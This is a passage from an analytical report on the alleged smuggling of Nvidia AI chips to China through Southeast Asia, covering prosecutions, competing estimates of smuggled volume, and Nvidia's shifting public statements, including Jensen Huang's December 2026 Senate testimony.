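Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to the three original conspiracy counts and a fourth count concerning obstruction of justice. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. He made an agreement with prosecutors, but Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that any cooperation terms were undisclosed.

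Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reported that Liaw's trial had moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that could matter to the defence. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

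Sun pleaded guilty to conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime, so his plea does not establish how many servers reached China. It also does not prove that Liaw or Chang took part, because Sun admitted only his own conduct. If he testifies against Liaw, the defence can question him about what he stands to gain.

Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, has said that the accused deceived the company, which cut ties with all three. The allegations partly support him, since Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and ordered audits, and prosecutors say the dummy servers were meant to fool those staff. But two of the accused held senior jobs at the company, and *How prosecutors allege* reports an allegation that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted.

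In a related case, Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over forged documents for exports of AI servers to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Those indicted reportedly include an Nvidia senior manager and two Super Micro employees.

### Untested charges over Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand

Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California. Prosecutors charged them with violating the export control act by sending chips to China without a licence between October 2022 and July 2025. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the complaint names Nvidia's H100.

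According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint*, investigators reviewed export records, business records and company websites. They found that ALX had sent a shipment in December 2024, and at least 20 earlier ones, to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX had received no money from the companies it was supposedly exporting to. Its payments came from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

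This mismatch is good evidence that the declared recipients were not the real buyers. It doesn't quite prove that the chips went to China, because a Chinese company could pay for hardware it planned to use in Malaysia. The phones that agents seized from Geng and Yang could provide that proof, since prosecutors say they contained messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law.

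There is less evidence about the 20 earlier shipments. The announcement describes the contents of only the December 2024 shipment, which was falsely labelled. The earlier shipments fit a pattern, but prosecutors would need invoices or messages to prove which of them contained barred chips.

In Florida, prosecutors charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen with conspiring to export chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four exports in the scheme. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped the third, of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s, and the fourth, of 50 H200s.

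Ho and Li owned Janford Realtor, the Tampa company that allegedly bought the chips and that, despite its name, had never taken part in a property deal. Raymond allegedly supplied chips through his Alabama electronics company. Fortune (2025) reported that the indictment describes him as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia products, which would mean that chips can leave the authorised supply chain through a licensed distributor as well as through a false buyer.

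All four face charges of violating the act, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. Ho and Raymond also face individual money-laundering counts. The group allegedly received over $3.89 million from China to fund the scheme. That is about $9,700 for each of the 400 A100s, so it probably did not also pay for the supercomputers and H200s.

The newest and much larger case is against Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in California. He was arrested on 1 October 2026 and accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that he allegedly sent them through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, using false documents about their users and destinations. Lui faces one count each of conspiring to violate export law, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money.

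In one alleged deal, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, close to the $273,000 per server implied by figures in the Singapore fraud case. If the others cost about the same, $300 million would have bought nearly 1,100 servers.

Between January and October 2024, EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. ALX's payments allegedly came from China and Hong Kong, so a bank clerk could have noticed that the payer and the declared recipient were in different countries. Payments from Malaysia for goods bound for Malaysia would look more ordinary. The payers in Lui's case are still unusual, because a shipping company has little use for AI servers of its own.

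### How the evidence compares with trade data

Prosecutors have not published all their evidence, but they described the main kinds when they announced the charges:

| Evidence | ALX | Florida | Gatekeeper | Super Micro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages or conversations | messages on seized phones | none described | conversations about misleading officials | messages in encrypted apps |
| Payments | from China and Hong Kong | from China | from China | from Company-1, through New York banks |
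| False papers | shipping label | contracts and export papers | shipping papers | end-user records |
| Goods | none described | two exports stopped | chips seized | photographs of dummy servers |
| Guilty plea | none | none | Hsu and Hao Global | Sun |
| National trade totals | none cited | none cited | none cited | none cited |

Investigators in the ALX case used customs records of individual shipments. Unlike national totals, these records named each recipient, so investigators could check whether that company had paid.

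Most of the alleged shipments were also too small to stand out in import data. If all 400 A100s in the Florida case had gone through Malaysia at $9,700 each, they would have added less than 0.1% to the $4.88 billion of GPU imports that TrendForce reported for 2024. The Super Micro shipments could have been visible, because the $510 million worth that allegedly went to China in a few weeks equals 19% of Malaysia's reported GPU imports for April 2025. However, prosecutors have not said that Company-1 was in Malaysia, and even if it was, an analyst could have attributed the rise to data-centre construction.

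Prosecutors have to prove that a particular person knowingly broke the law, so messages about evading US controls are valuable evidence of what the sender knew. Trade totals, such as a rise in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, would be of limited use in court because they are not evidence of anyone's knowledge. They may still have helped officials decide which companies to look at, but prosecutors have seldom disclosed how an investigation began.

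No cooperating witness has been publicly confirmed in these cases. Sun is an obvious candidate because he has an agreement with prosecutors and a co-defendant awaiting trial. Hsu may be another. He pleaded guilty seven weeks before agents arrested Yuan, and the Justice Department announced the plea only after also arresting Gong. This timing would fit with Hsu helping investigators, but investigators may also have wanted to avoid alerting the other suspects.

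### What the cases establish about Southeast Asia

Only Sun's guilty plea clearly concerns Southeast Asia. It is strong evidence that people conspired to send Nvidia servers to China through a company in the region, but prosecutors have not named the company or its country. The allegations specifically about Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand all come from charges that no court has tested.

The charges support one another, because prosecutors in California and Florida described similar routes for different companies, chips and years. But the cases are not completely independent. Investigators who already regard Singapore and Malaysia as common transshipment points are more likely to examine shipments that go there, and the same prosecutors' office in California brought the ALX and EarthMade cases.

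The final users remain largely unknown. The Gatekeeper complaints refer to a Chinese AI technology company without naming it, and the Super Micro announcement mentions only customers in China. Prosecutors may know more, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly discussed delivery locations in China in their messages. But prosecutors have published nothing that connects the hardware to DeepSeek or another named AI developer.

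Any role of the Chinese government is also unproven. Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI assistant director, alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that Lui had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to "the Chinese government". This is the most direct official claim of Chinese government involvement in these cases. But prosecutors could convict Lui of all three charges without proving who the final buyer was, so even a conviction might not show that the government bought the technology.

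The Florida indictment describes China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and using AI for its military. That aim helps explain why the United States restricts the chips, but it is not evidence that Chinese officials ordered any of them. Prosecutors have not charged any official of China, Singapore or Malaysia in the five cases.

### Why these cases are not a typical sample

Dennis added up four of the cases to get $974 million, but warned that the figures measure different things. The sum is also a poor guide to the total volume of smuggling, because the cases that reach court are not typical of all shipments.

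Agents arrested nearly all the defendants in the United States. The exception is Chang, who was based in Taiwan and was still at large when the charges were announced. A broker in Shenzhen who buys servers from a Malaysian reseller may break the same US law without using an American office, warehouse or bank. US agents are less likely to discover such a sale and would find it much harder to arrest anyone.

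Suppose Americans organise 100 smuggled shipments and foreigners organise 400. If agents discover 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, they will have 20 cases against Americans and 4 against foreigners. Five out of six cases will be against Americans, although Americans organised only a fifth of the shipments. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so an analyst can't estimate the number of shipments from the number of cases.

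Clumsy smugglers are probably overrepresented in these cases too. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, prosecutors describe a plan to buy 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a company in Thailand. One of the accused, Tommy Shad English, certified in writing that the servers were not going to China and paid over $20 million towards them. He then asked the seller to add his two associates to an email thread about its compliance review. The seller noticed that one of them had a company in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chipmaker could not verify the end user in Thailand either, and the sale fell through.

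The three men also allegedly discussed the plan in text messages, in which one warned another not to mention China. They are presumed innocent. This order and a later one for 500 servers both failed. Smugglers who made fewer mistakes would be more likely to get their servers delivered and less likely to be charged.

Prosecutors also tend to bring the cases they think they can win, so they may not pursue a shipment that was probably illegal if the messages are missing or the chips have disappeared. The cases cannot be used to estimate what share of servers sent to Southeast Asia goes on to China, because investigators do not publish a list of the shipments they checked and found lawful.

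The charges and arrests came years after the alleged conduct began. English placed his first order in October 2023, and prosecutors charged him in March 2026. Lui allegedly made his shipments in 2023 and 2024 and was arrested in October 2026. If later investigations take as long, charges over servers smuggled in 2026 may not come until 2028 or 2029.

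## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

Because the detection rate is unknown, researchers estimating the total number of smuggled chips have to guess how many shipments went undetected. They usually start with the black market in China or with chips that went missing abroad, estimate the size of the visible part, and extrapolate.

### The CNAS estimate for 2024

The most widely cited estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was about 140,000, meaning they thought the true number was equally likely to be higher or lower.

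An earlier paper by the same researchers, CNAS (2023), gave a much lower best guess: that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would enter China that year. They raised their estimate mainly because newspapers began to report much larger deals. In one deal, described by The Information, a broker helped a Chinese company order 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian shell company.

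Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for single cards. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

Grunewald and Fist seem to have derived an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024 from listings in which sellers stated their stock. The figure is weak because those sellers may be unusual and anyone can claim a large stock in a listing. Grunewald and Fist thought some of the listings were fake, and treated the search mainly as evidence that a black market existed.

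### What drives the range

The estimate of 140,000 chips comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range the researchers consider plausible, calculates a total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is, provided the ranges are sensible.

The simulation covers two smuggling routes. In the first, many small sellers buy chips through shell companies:

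chips per year = number of sellers × chips per seller

Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers and verified 25 of them. The middle values, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, which gives roughly 118,000 chips a year.

Most of the uncertainty comes from sales per seller, which also has the poorest evidence. The top of its range is nearly 60 times the bottom, compared with four times for the number of sellers. Grunewald and Fist took news reports to suggest an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, which would mean only 15,000 chips from 75 sellers. They chose a higher figure because journalists had also found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. That is reasonable, but it makes the median depend largely on a judgement about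 how common such orders were.

In the second route, between one and ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40% to 99% of them to China. That could add 4,000 to 990,000 chips. However, Grunewald and Fist gave a 20% chance that smugglers used both routes, a 75% chance that they used only the first, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

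Later allegations look more like the second route. In the Super Micro case, for example, prosecutors say a single company ordered servers worth billions of dollars as if for its own use. If such schemes were already large in 2024, the median may be too low. But Grunewald and Fist acknowledged that they focused on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated its difficulties.

In one passage they wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, and in another that this was more likely than not. The second wording fits the model better, since its results imply a probability of only about 60%. They also cited Nvidia's "exports to Singapore", at 18% of revenue, as a sign of diversion. That figure was revenue by billing location, not exports, though they did not use it in the simulation.

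### A billion dollars in three months

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China illegally in the three months after the US tightened its controls that April. It cited sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025). It found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was widely available.

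Contracts are better evidence than a simulation, because each one records a particular sale. But the estimate is in dollars, and black-market prices include a large and variable markup. One trader reportedly charged $103 million for a consignment that would have cost about $50 million from the server maker. Epoch AI converted the $1 billion estimate into roughly 24,000 chips, assuming that a little over half were B200s.

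Multiplying the three-month figure by four could overstate the annual total. The US had just restricted the H20, so Chinese buyers had an unusually strong reason to turn to smugglers in those months.

### Epoch AI and ChinaTalk

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power based on a chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations, so a B200 counts as about 2.5 and an H20 as about 0.15. Epoch AI's median estimate for the number of actual chips is 466,000.

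Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. It first listed alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which totaled 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this total to account for allegations that might be false or shipments that might have failed, and scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling.

Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, for which it assumed a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote puts the top at 60%. If known cases accounted for 150,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10%, 600,000 at 25% and fewer than 190,000 at 80%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its median partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

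Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, and the amount smuggled in each is uncertain. Epoch AI listed Super Micro at $2.5 billion, the value of everything the Southeast Asian buyer ordered. In a May 2026 letter, the Senate Banking Committee used the $510 million that prosecutors specifically allege went to China. Epoch AI used $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion in its simulation, because prosecutors allege in the indictment that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. For Megaspeed, it used a range from zero to the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it checked the company's data centres.

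For the Texas company Hao Global, Epoch AI counted only the 1,776 chips believed to have reached China according to the plea agreement, although $160 million would have bought far more. For the Singapore fraud cases, it assumed about 15,600 H100s, but police have not published which chips the servers contained.

The second estimate covers sales inside China and uses CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and their sales in 2024. Its median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the estimate based on the list of cases. Epoch AI combined the two by averaging their simulated results. This narrowed the range and raised its lower limit to 290,000, which is higher than the lower limit of either estimate. Narrowing the range this way assumes that the two estimates have independent errors. Both rely partly on the same news reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

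*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. It adds 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to CNAS's figure of 140,000 chips for 2024. The 2025 figure was 240,000 before the Super Micro charges, so that one case raised it by 30%. The total also counts every CNAS chip as one H100. Epoch AI's conversion puts CNAS's chips at only about 103,000 H100-equivalents, because many were older A100s.

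The three estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent, because the later two draw on the first. In April 2026, Epoch AI also added its smuggling estimate to its data on who owns the world's AI chips, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Checking the estimate against those data would therefore partly mean comparing it with itself.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used documents to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, just over 1% of the Financial Times figure. C4ADS considered its total almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the documents.

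### The larger sums of November 2026

In November 2026, The Information reported that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had helped arrange Nvidia chip shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, attributed this to two people who know her and wrote that Chinese companies had moved about 240,000 barred chips into China. Tom's Hardware gave the same account in *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion*. Dividing the dollar figure by the number of chips gives about $31,000 per chip, a plausible price for H100s.

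It is less clear that all 240,000 chips entered China. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026), which relays a Korean broadcast, describes a network that supplied chips "or access to their computing power". It adds that the broadcast did not establish how much hardware reached China. This account is third-hand, but The Information's own sources also said that Megaspeed had either rented out its chips from Southeast Asia or shipped them to China. Chips that stayed in Malaysia would not belong in a count of smuggled goods. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

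The $13.3 billion in Megaspeed's internal records is even further from an estimate of smuggling. AsiaOne reported that the total covers customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans as well as equipment orders, and that the records do not show hardware reaching China. One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from an Alibaba subsidiary for 615 computing systems. Another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system, close to the price of 72 Blackwell chips, so the deposit may have covered the full price of the hardware. That makes it more likely that the total counts some servers twice.

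These figures therefore measure different things:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | chips smuggled into China (model) | 2024 | about 140,000 |
| Financial Times | black-market value of smuggled chips | three months of 2025 | at least $1 billion |
| Epoch AI | smuggled computing power (model) | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
| ChinaTalk | smuggled computing power (model) | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents |
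| C4ADS | shipments named in documents | 2023–2025 | $13.4 million |
| The Information | chips obtained through one network | about three years | 240,000 chips, $7.5 billion |
| AsiaOne | Megaspeed's contracts, lawful or not | 2024–2025 | $13.3 billion |

Some published figures count only chips that companies planned to install and may never have obtained. Quartz, for example, reported in 2025 that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips.

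### How one server can become five

Adding up advertisements and news reports can count the same chips more than once. Suppose a smuggler brings one server with eight H100s into Shenzhen. Three resellers advertise it, each hoping to earn a commission on the sale. One newspaper interviews the smuggler, and another sees the buyer's contract. Neither publishes a serial number, so readers can't tell that both articles are about the same server.

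An analyst might then assume that only a quarter of smuggled chips come to light, and multiply the total by four:

| What the analyst adds up | Chips counted | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The actual server | 8 | 32 |
| Three advertisements | 24 | 96 |
| Two newspaper reports | 16 | 64 |
| Advertisements and reports together | 40 | 160 |

The worst total is five times the true number, and correcting for undetected smuggling increased the error from 32 chips to 128. Totals in dollars can be inflated in a similar way. If the trader with the $103 million consignment had bought it for $50 million, adding both contracts would give $153 million for one set of chips.

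The same problem affects the real estimates. If three different sellers had advertised each chip in CNAS's marketplace search, the implied stock would fall from about 100,000 chips to about 33,000. The simulation's result for the first route would halve if each chip passed through two of the sellers before reaching a user. Grunewald and Fist allowed for sellers with several online shops and for sellers with nothing to sell, but their appendix does not mention chips that pass through several sellers.

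Epoch AI avoided the most obvious double counting by averaging its two estimates instead of adding them. It also warned that some of the servers in the Financial Times report might be those in the Super Micro indictment. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers went to China in April and May 2025, within the three months the newspaper covered, so these could account for up to about half of the $1 billion it reported.

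Other errors make the totals too low. A seller with 400 chips in stock who restocks four times a year sells 1,600, and the largest smugglers may not need to advertise. Double counting therefore makes a particular total less reliable, but it does not show that the true number is smaller.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia told the Financial Times that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", PC Gamer reported. The newspaper found no evidence that Nvidia knew of or took part in the sales. Grunewald and Fist had already argued that a lack of detailed records does not show that smuggling is rare, because chip companies often do not know where their products end up after several resales. Their argument is fair, but it supports a wide range of possible totals more than it supports 140,000.

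Nvidia also argued that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", according to Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* (2025). The company does not support unauthorised products. ChinaTalk partly agreed, saying it was unclear how well smuggled chips would work in large clusters without Nvidia's help. But the argument concerns how useful the chips are, and buyers may still have paid for them. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips often cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States, which weakens the economic part of Nvidia's argument, although Epoch AI put typical markups at 50% to 100%.

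Nvidia later said that it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the 50,000 missing chips, and Jensen Huang said it had "counted every one". Grunewald pointed out that Nvidia had not said how many it found there. If all of them were there, Epoch AI's list of cases would shrink from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. Its final estimate would fall by less, because the simulation already allowed for that possibility.

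Nvidia does not appear to have published a detailed response to either the CNAS model or Epoch AI's.

### What the number means for policy

Grunewald and Fist cite a Reuters report that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024. The table compares these lawful purchases with three possible levels of smuggling that year, using Epoch AI's conversion for CNAS's mix of chips. The highest level is roughly the top of CNAS's 90% range, as Epoch AI reports it.

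| Smuggled chips | Share of H20s by number | Share of H20s by computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 5% |
| 140,000 | 14% | about 70% |
| 770,000 | 77% | about 390% |

At the median estimate, smugglers would have supplied one chip for every seven H20s, but about 70% as much raw computing power as the H20s, which matters most for training. For running finished models, 140,000 H100s would add only about 12% to the capacity of a million H20s, based on the Institute for Progress's rating.

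If about 10,000 chips were smuggled, the US government's decisions about which chips Nvidia may sell to China mattered much more than smuggling. If several hundred thousand were smuggled, a ban on the H20 could do little without much better enforcement, and the case for requiring licences for whole countries, as the US did in November 2026, would be stronger.

The number of smuggled chips also affects how much the government should spend on enforcement. Grunewald and Fist argued for a larger BIS budget partly because, based on their estimate of smuggling volume, smugglers could probably spend more than fifteen times what the agency could spend on enforcing the chip controls. If smugglers' profits are proportional to the number of chips, the ratio would be only about one to one at 10,000 chips.

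Even perfect enforcement against smuggling would not stop Chinese companies from using chips remotely. ChinaTalk estimated that they could use about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. It considered the remote-access estimate the most uncertain part of its count.

### What the Senate hearing left open

Jensen Huang's testimony on 3 December 2026 did not produce a total. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026), now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the most important aim of that week's hearings was to learn how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received, and McGuire found Huang's answers evasive.

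McGuire's question combines chips imported by Chinese-controlled shell companies with chips sent on to China, and for Megaspeed these two numbers could be very different. If Megaspeed was a shell company under Chinese control, all of the 136,000 or more chips it imported would count, even if they are all still in Southeast Asia. If it was independent, only chips that went on to China would count, and there could be none.

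McGuire gave some reasons to suspect that Megaspeed was a shell company. It became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang to a new Singapore company. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year and later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. These facts raise questions about who financed and controlled Megaspeed, but they do not show where its servers went.

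McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to each data centre in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Nvidia's records alone would not be enough, because Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other suppliers after Nvidia stopped selling to it. A complete list of deliveries would set an upper limit on how many chips could have left those data centres, replacing the guesses about sellers and detection rates. Someone would still have to check which machines are there to find out how many chips did leave.

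## Nvidia's denials and the interests behind each account

For most of 2025, Nvidia publicly maintained that there was no evidence of diversion, so it did not discuss how many of its chips smugglers had taken to China. In December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators under oath that he believed smuggling was happening.

### "Tall tales" and two-ton systems

On 30 April 2025, two weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, the US AI company Anthropic published its views on the rule in *Securing America's compute advantage*. The paper called chip smuggling a major threat and cited documented cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. It said Chinese firms had set up shell companies in third countries, and that smugglers had hidden processors in a fake pregnancy belly and packed graphics chips with live lobsters.

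An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed Anthropic's claims that chips had been smuggled in a fake pregnant belly and alongside live lobsters, saying US firms should compete rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way. The spokesperson also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, also quoted Anthropic's answer that national security mattered more than any one company's interest and that the use of shell companies was well documented.

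Both incidents were real. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled*, a woman carried 200 CPUs in a prosthetic belly in 2022, and two men smuggled graphics chips with lobsters in 2023. But Anthropic had chosen poor examples, since CPUs are general-purpose processors and one person smuggling some shows little about the trade in AI servers. Nvidia's reply did not address the shell companies, which were the more serious part of Anthropic's claim.

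Huang went further on 17 May, telling Bloomberg in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." His reasons, according to *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025), were that a Grace Blackwell system weighs "nearly two tons", so nobody could put one in a backpack, and that buyers monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying.

By then, the Commerce Department had reportedly asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China, and Singapore had brought its first fraud charges. This was some evidence of smuggling, but it did not prove that any particular chip had reached China. Huang could fairly have said that Nvidia had found no proof, but his claim was broader. US prosecutors now allege that at least $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, in the weeks before the interview,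 though Huang may well not have known about the shipments.

The size of Nvidia's systems is weak evidence against smuggling. A Blackwell rack would not fit in a traveller's suitcase, but a freight company could ship one with false papers, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case describe servers going to China in unmarked boxes. Many of the machines in the alleged schemes were eight-chip servers, which are far lighter than a Blackwell rack. CNAS researchers also found more Chinese listings for single cards, which fit in a backpack, than for whole servers.

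Nvidia came to rely more on another argument, that smuggled hardware was not worth having. In 2025 it had called data centres built with it a "losing proposition". In June 2026 Huang told shareholders that they were a dead end because Nvidia would not provide support or repairs (The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026)). According to the same article, a server with Nvidia's B300 chips sold for roughly $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double the US list price, so buyers presumably expected it to work.

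### The Senate hearing of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, members of the House of Representatives questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), he admitted in that session that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Two days later he testified before the Senate Banking Committee for a little over three hours, his first public testimony since the Megaspeed affair became a national scandal in November.

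Tim Scott, the chairman, asked whether Megaspeed "or someone else" was smuggling chips. Huang named no one but said he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. He said there were "sources of leakages" in the long supply chain between Nvidia and the data centres, according to a transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said the end users were "not my customers", Mollman and Feldman reported.

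This description of the supply chain is accurate, and it is also convenient for Nvidia because it places the smuggling after the company's own sales. The chain was just as long in May 2025, when Huang cited the buyers' self-monitoring as a reason for confidence.

In his written statement, Huang said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently. He announced a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls.

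Senators of both parties were hostile. Scott told Huang that he could join the "cleanup crew" or the "coverup crew", according to Hendrix. Scott also complained about Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. US rules had generally allowed this until two weeks before the hearing.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying about smuggling. She said he had sworn there was no evidence of it when The New York Times already had the story on its front page. Warren did not say when he made this denial. The May 2025 interview was not under oath, and it came five months before the newspaper's investigation of Megaspeed. To show that Huang lied, she would also need evidence of what he knew at the time. Gioino reported that a Republican senator is seeking letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told Nvidia.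 These letters could help settle the question.

Huang said at the hearing, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, 2026). PolitiFact found that several of his answers appeared to contradict his earlier comments (PBS News, *Fact-checking Jensen Huang's Senate testimony against his past comments*, 2026). A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

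### The unopened boxes in Malaysia

Huang also testified that Nvidia had sent staff to Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia, and that they "reported that there was no evidence" to support the claims of diversion. Under further questioning, he said Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let them inspect some of the boxes of chips it had not yet installed, according to Malaysiakini. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a list of companies that Nvidia would not supply. Huang said he learned of this later.

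The visits therefore support a narrower conclusion than "no evidence of diversion in Malaysia". They covered one company, and the staff did not see inside every box, so some boxes could have held the wrong servers or none.

The order of events also raises a problem for Nvidia. It listed Megaspeed in June 2025, so its staff must have come across the unopened boxes by then. In October 2025 it told The New York Times that it had fully vetted Megaspeed, visited several times and confirmed that the company was not diverting chips. The Straits Times' *The most glaring contradiction in Jensen Huang’s testimony* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, contrasts this assurance with Huang's reported inability to recall basic facts about Megaspeed in the House interview. Nvidia may have inspected the boxes between June and October and satisfied itself. If it didn't, it left the most relevant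 thing its staff had found out of its assurance.

### Better evidence or more willingness to admit it

The evidence of smuggling did improve a great deal between the denial and the admission:

| Date | Nvidia's position | Evidence that had recently become public |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | no evidence of any diversion | fraud charges in Singapore |
| October 2025 | Megaspeed is not diverting chips | US charges against the owners of ALX Solutions |
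| June 2026 | smuggled data centres are a dead end | Alan Hsu's guilty plea, the Super Micro indictment |
| December 2026 | computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled | Ting-Wei Sun's guilty plea, the Shanghai loan filing |

Better evidence does not fully explain the timing of Huang's plain admission, which came a year after the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that Hsu had admitted smuggling Nvidia chips. In the meantime, Nvidia called a report of "phantom" data centres far-fetched. Three months later, prosecutors alleged that the Super Micro defendants had used dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

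By December 2026 Huang also had much less to gain from a denial. He was under oath, Congress was demanding documents, and BIS had already imposed the licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia that an earlier admission might have encouraged. The evidence seems to have made his old position untenable by the end of 2025, and the pressure of the scandal probably explains why he abandoned it when he did.

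Part of the delay has an innocent explanation, since Nvidia's lawyers would have had good reason to stop executives from commenting on open criminal cases. That would explain the company's silence, but not why it dismissed particular reports as implausible.

### What each party stood to gain

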